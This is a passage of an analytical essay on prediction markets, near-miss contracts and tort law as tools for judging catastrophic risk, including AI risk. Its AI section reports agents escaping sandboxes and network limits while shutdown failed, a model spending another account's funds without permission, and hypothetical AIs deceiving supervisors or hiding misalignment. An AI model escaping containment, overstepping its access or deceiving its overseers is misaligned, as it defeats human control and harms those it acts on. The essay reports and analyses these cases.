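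The model shows how that could happen. In an earlier LessWrong thread about catastrophe markets, a commenter worried that the 3% of participants who were joking or expected the Rapture would obscure a true risk of 0.5%. Another commenter pointed out that he was thinking of a poll. In a market, anyone can bet against the jokers. But if the jokers hold 3% of the money and bet as if doom were certain, the price rises to about 3.5%. They lose everything after one quiet year, yet if new jokers replace them every January, the price will be just as high the next year.

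Traders' reluctance to tie up money for years may also keep long shots overpriced. According to Bürgi and colleagues, earlier research on the exchange InTrade found long shots overpriced in contracts far from closing but not in those close to it, and this reluctance could explain the difference.

None of this shows that a market would overprice extinction, because Kalshi's buyers expected to live to be paid, and the study used only prices from the last ten days before a market closed. But for a survivable catastrophe, Armstrong's confidence that the price would be too low looks misplaced.

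### Whether other questions can supply the feedback

If nobody can score forecasts of extinction, perhaps we can judge whom to trust by forecasters' scores on other questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions.

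The participants worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

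Nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the others will say. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI at 0.088%, well below their group as a whole. This may not mean that better judges see less danger, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who talk to each other a lot. Like Demski's panel of judges, reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that everyone shares.

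Some of the short-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 and finds almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts a quiet year will do well on such a test until a catastrophe happens.

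Superforecasters and experts scored equally overall, but their relative accuracy varied widely by subject. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. If the two groups had been equally rich Kelly bettors, the experts would have held 79% of their combined money after that question alone. The experts did worse on green hydrogen and carbon capture, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more.

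The olympiad result bears on extinction risk, at least indirectly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress, their own reasoning suggests that their risk estimates were too low. The olympiad result doesn't show whether 1% is the right figure once such AI exists.

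AI forecasters now perform about as well as teams of professionals, but they have the same limitation. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus scored 173 of them on 297 questions, all due to resolve by May. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for questions resolving by that year whose answers would change their minds about AI. The worried participants initially put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

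## Betting on near misses, and what that offers for AI risk

Armstrong's remedy is a market in near misses, where optimists could lose money as well as pessimists and the exchange would still exist to pay the winners. Suppose Nora now puts the yearly chance of a serious nuclear near miss at 20%, and Tom puts it at 5%. They start equally rich and bet as before. After a decade with two near misses, Nora has 80% of the money, and after a decade with none, Tom has 85%. Less money than that changed hands over fifty quiet years when they bet on the catastrophe itself.

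### The factor nobody bets on

The price of a near-miss contract is not yet an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Getting one takes a multiplication:

annual risk of catastrophe = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

For the second factor, a commenter under Armstrong's post suggested that other fields see one accident for every 100 to 400 near misses. At two near misses a decade, or 0.2 a year, the annual risk would then be between 0.05% and 0.2%. Traders can bet on the rate of near misses, but no bet depends on whether the ratio is 100 or 400.

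The commenter links to a LessWrong post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near misses*, where the ratios vary much more widely. Industrial research suggests 50 to 100 near misses per accident, and other surveys give 300, 600 and 3,000, partly because each industry defines a near miss differently. One reader of the post used such ratios to estimate the risk of nuclear winter. He assumed 63 years of cold war per century, 0.1 to 1 near miss a year during those years, and one nuclear winter per 100 to 3,000 near misses. His estimates ran from 0.21% to 63% a century. A betting market could narrow the tenfold uncertainty about how often near misses happen, but it would leave the thirtyfold uncertainty about the ratio of near misses to nuclear winters.

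Armstrong's feedback problem now applies to the second factor instead of the whole risk. Experience narrows estimates of that factor very slowly. If one near miss in ten led to catastrophe, the chance of surviving twenty would be only 12%, so twenty escapes are good evidence against a ratio that high. But the chance is 82% if the ratio is one in 100 and 95% if it is one in 400, so the same record barely helps distinguish between those two ratios. Someone who believes the ratio is one in 3,000 when it is really one in 100 will probably see no evidence of the error until the catastrophe happens.

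For asteroids, geometry can be used to estimate what fraction of near misses would be hits. The Earth covers about 1/3,600 of the area inside the Moon's orbit, so roughly one in 3,600 of the meteors that cross that area would hit the Earth, or somewhat more once you allow for its gravity. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the chance that a war scare leads to war.

Near misses can even make people's judgment worse. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin on why people fail to prepare for known hazards such as hurricanes. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen then underestimate the danger and take more risks. A trader who lost money betting on the number of near misses might therefore raise his estimate of how often they occur but lower his estimate of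 how badly they can end.

### Which events count

Another commenter asked Armstrong which nuclear incidents he would count as near misses. The candidates were the Cuban missile crisis, General MacArthur's push to use nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War, the Berlin airlift, Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision not to pass on a false report of an American launch, and the 1961 crash of a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs. The reply was that in other fields a near miss is a situation that needs urgent action to prevent an accident, as when a driver brakes hard.

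Petrov's case fits that definition. The Berlin airlift is doubtful, because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. The B-52 could have caused a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, but that probably would not have ended civilisation, so it needs a much lower ratio than the Cuban crisis. Armstrong's example of a conventional war involving a nuclear power may not include a narrow escape. Any contract has to define a near miss, and a ratio borrowed from an industry that defines it differently won't apply.

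Secrecy is another problem, because traders would be forecasting only the near misses that become public before a contract settles. In the discussion of the frequency post, one participant guessed that the public knows of only one nuclear near miss in ten. The story of an American missile crew on Okinawa who refused to act on a false launch order came out decades later. For engineered diseases, Armstrong suggested counting accidental releases from laboratories, which he said happen "depressingly often".

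A commenter also asked why anyone would put money into such a market. Armstrong answered that futarchy's betting markets generally need outside funding anyway. Prediction markets already attract plenty of gamblers. Traders exchanged about $142 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several outcomes in one bet (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). A sponsor would have to pay some of these traders to study laboratory accidents instead.

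### Causing accidents and hiding them

Demski's worry that prediction markets reward people for causing rare events applies more strongly to near misses than to extinction, because the saboteur survives to collect. If a contract that pays a dollar in the event of a near miss costs 10 cents, someone who can cause the near miss makes a profit of 900%, while someone who can prevent it stakes 90 cents to win 10, a profit of 11%.

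Demski proposed to even out the two sides' returns by requiring buyers of the unlikely side to lock up extra money and by lending money to buyers of the other side. The saboteur would then put down 90 cents to make 90 cents, and the guard 10 cents to make 10 cents, so both would double their stakes. But the saboteur would still make nine times as much per contract. Honest forecasters of rare events would also earn a lower return, as Demski admits.

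It is unclear how many people would act on such an incentive. In the comments on Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a post about bets on advanced AI, one participant predicted that a large enough reward for catastrophe would soon lead somebody to do something horrible. Another replied that anyone can already buy oil futures, bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, but that no wave of such attacks had followed. The first participant answered that criminals prefer less risky methods. Hiding a near miss is one such method, since a laboratory manager who has bet against accidents can win by not reporting one.

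Exchanges do punish some insiders. In August 2026, Kalshi disclosed that it had fined a congressional candidate and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race (Levy 2026, *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*). But a ban on insiders also keeps out the people who know about hidden accidents. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insiders' bets exposing what governments wanted to conceal. A near-miss market would partly need this kind of exposure.

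Under futarchy, near-miss prices could also favour a dangerous policy even if nobody cheats. Suppose a country replaces the officers who check its missile warnings with an automatic launch system. Officers can no longer catch false alarms, as Petrov did, so recorded near misses fall from two a decade to one. But if one near miss in 25 now leads to war, instead of one in 100, the annual risk doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. A law that forces laboratories to report accidents could instead raise the count while making the laboratories safer.

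### Settling bets with an estimate

Hanson's proposal to include escaped catastrophes in the welfare measure avoids some of this, because it replaces a count with a probability. Evaluators would estimate afterward how likely the country had been to be destroyed. The official score would average actual welfare and welfare after destruction, weighted by the estimated chances of survival and destruction. Traders could then lose money for ignoring a danger even if no catastrophe occurred.

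In the earlier example, prices favoured policy N despite its 5% risk of extinction. Hanson's measure would favour the safer policy Q if evaluators recognised at least about 62% of each policy's risk. If they recognised only half, N would win again, by 0.780 to 0.776. Evaluators could use archives and interviews to give the Cuban missile crisis more weight than a minor false alarm. But, like the judges in Demski's design, they would have to estimate for themselves how likely each incident was to end in disaster.

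*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a different design, which has no official evaluators and settles bets using the last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, it pays most of the earlier forecasters according to how much closer they moved the estimate to the final forecast.

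If the previous forecast was q₀, yours is q and the final one is r, your payment is proportional to

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose you raise the estimate from 2% to 5%, and the organiser multiplies scores by $1,000. You earn about $6.80 if the final forecast is 4% and lose about $12.10 if it is 2%.

The final forecaster is a reasonable stand-in for the outcome because she has seen everyone else's forecast and has her own evidence. This gives earlier forecasters a motive to mislead her, so the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, which puts several independent forecasters between her and anyone who is scored. With enough of them, a scored forecaster has too little influence on her forecast to make lying worthwhile. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster then does best by being honest if the others are honest. Everyone could also repeat the same number,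 but scored forecasters would earn nothing because nobody would improve on the previous forecast.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk and start with the same beliefs. Each must also have private evidence that is informative but not overwhelming, and that is independent of other people's evidence given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on real forecasters, and they call such tests the most important next step. They also warn that small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit.

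For existential risk, the biggest difficulty is that the last forecaster may share everyone else's error, a problem reciprocal scoring also has. Manipulation is a smaller worry, because if five forecasters in a hundred are pushing the estimate in one direction, there is about a 5% chance that one of them comes last and sets everyone's payment. The design is most useful when later forecasters will know more than earlier ones. Fox had suggested a simpler form of this idea, in which people bet on how others will bet when they are closer to the event. The design offers little against an AI that gives no warning before it takes over.

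### What counts as a near miss for AI

In the comments on his post, Armstrong agreed that near misses are very hard to find for unfriendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals conflict with human survival. By 2026, there were plenty of candidates. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training on a search task got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, although it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the fix and tested further. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two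 and a half hours.

By the standard of the driver who brakes hard, this was a near miss, because safeguards failed and people had to intervene, but it is much less clear what it nearly led to. The chance of catastrophe was practically zero if the worst possible result was a spoiled training run, but the incident matters a great deal if a more capable model could have used the same gap to copy itself elsewhere. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a ratio, and the industrial figures of one in 100 or one in 400 don't obviously apply.

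Even counting the incidents is difficult. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI said its models had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, but Axios does not count this as an escape because the models had accidentally been given an internet connection. A contract on "escapes" would therefore count only the OpenAI incident.

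A broader contract would depend on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI releases its own reports of its models' misbehaviour, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists one about a research model that used another account's funds without permission on a cryptocurrency test network. If OpenAI published more such reports, the count would rise even if the danger stayed the same. The company may also have reason to publish fewer. The same page lists a report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over security incidents.

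Now suppose a regulator wants to ban live internet access during the training of the most advanced models. OpenAI said in October that it would stop allowing such access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The regulator sets up two conditional markets on the number of containment failures that AI companies will report next year. Traders expect six without the ban and two with it. The regulator learns that the ban should reduce reported failures, which is useful if those failures are themselves harmful. But the prices don't show whether the remaining two would be worse, or whether companies would just notice fewer failures. Customers may still give the finished models internet access, and a company that trains its models offline has fewer chances to see how the models misuse it.

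Decision selection bias could also distort the comparison. If the ban would pass only after a frightening incident, the prices could make it look harmful even if it worked.

Several narrower contracts would be more informative than one count. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early warning signs, each linked to the long-run danger in a different way. For AI, traders might separately forecast how often automatic shutdowns fail, how long breaches go unnoticed and how often models deceive the systems monitoring them. An outside evaluator could settle the bets. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give six people from METR, an AI safety organisation, access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic can still require redactions in what they publish.

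Existing AI contracts are further from the danger, and neither of these two examples pays out on harm caused by AI. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price of a contract on whether the company would pause by the end of the month. A pause might follow an alarming discovery, but it might also be a precaution or a response to political pressure, so even a perfect forecast would reveal little about the risk. Commercial questions don't always attract much money either. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a total trading volume of $319,365 and gave a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

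### Near misses in court

Liability law has a similar payout problem. A company that causes a large enough catastrophe will go bankrupt, or there may be no courts left to order it to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it from taking the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk.

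In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

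The jury's 0.2% is the same kind of estimate as the missing ratio in a near-miss market. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but points out that regulators have to make similar estimates before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine how the system failed. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but it doesn't make the 0.2% more reliable.

Also, the damages in his example match the risk only if deployment was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance was one in ten, the developer's expected bill for punitive damages was $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up the difference, but having to pay $20 billion might bankrupt the company. Some near misses would not lead to a lawsuit. Hugging Face might have a claim over the July incident, but it is hard to see who could sue over the September one.

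In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts the main objection, that the scheme fails for dangers that are unlikely to give a warning. Developers might also prevent the small injuries that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the larger risk. To discourage this, he would tie punitive damages to how closely the injury and the catastrophic risk rise and fall together, so that reducing only the injuries would not reduce the award. But a developer who prevented every small injury would still pay nothing. An AI that concealed its misalignment until it could attempt something more ambitious than a clinical trial might injure nobody before then. Its developer would face no lawsuits, and traders who had bet on near misses would lose their money.
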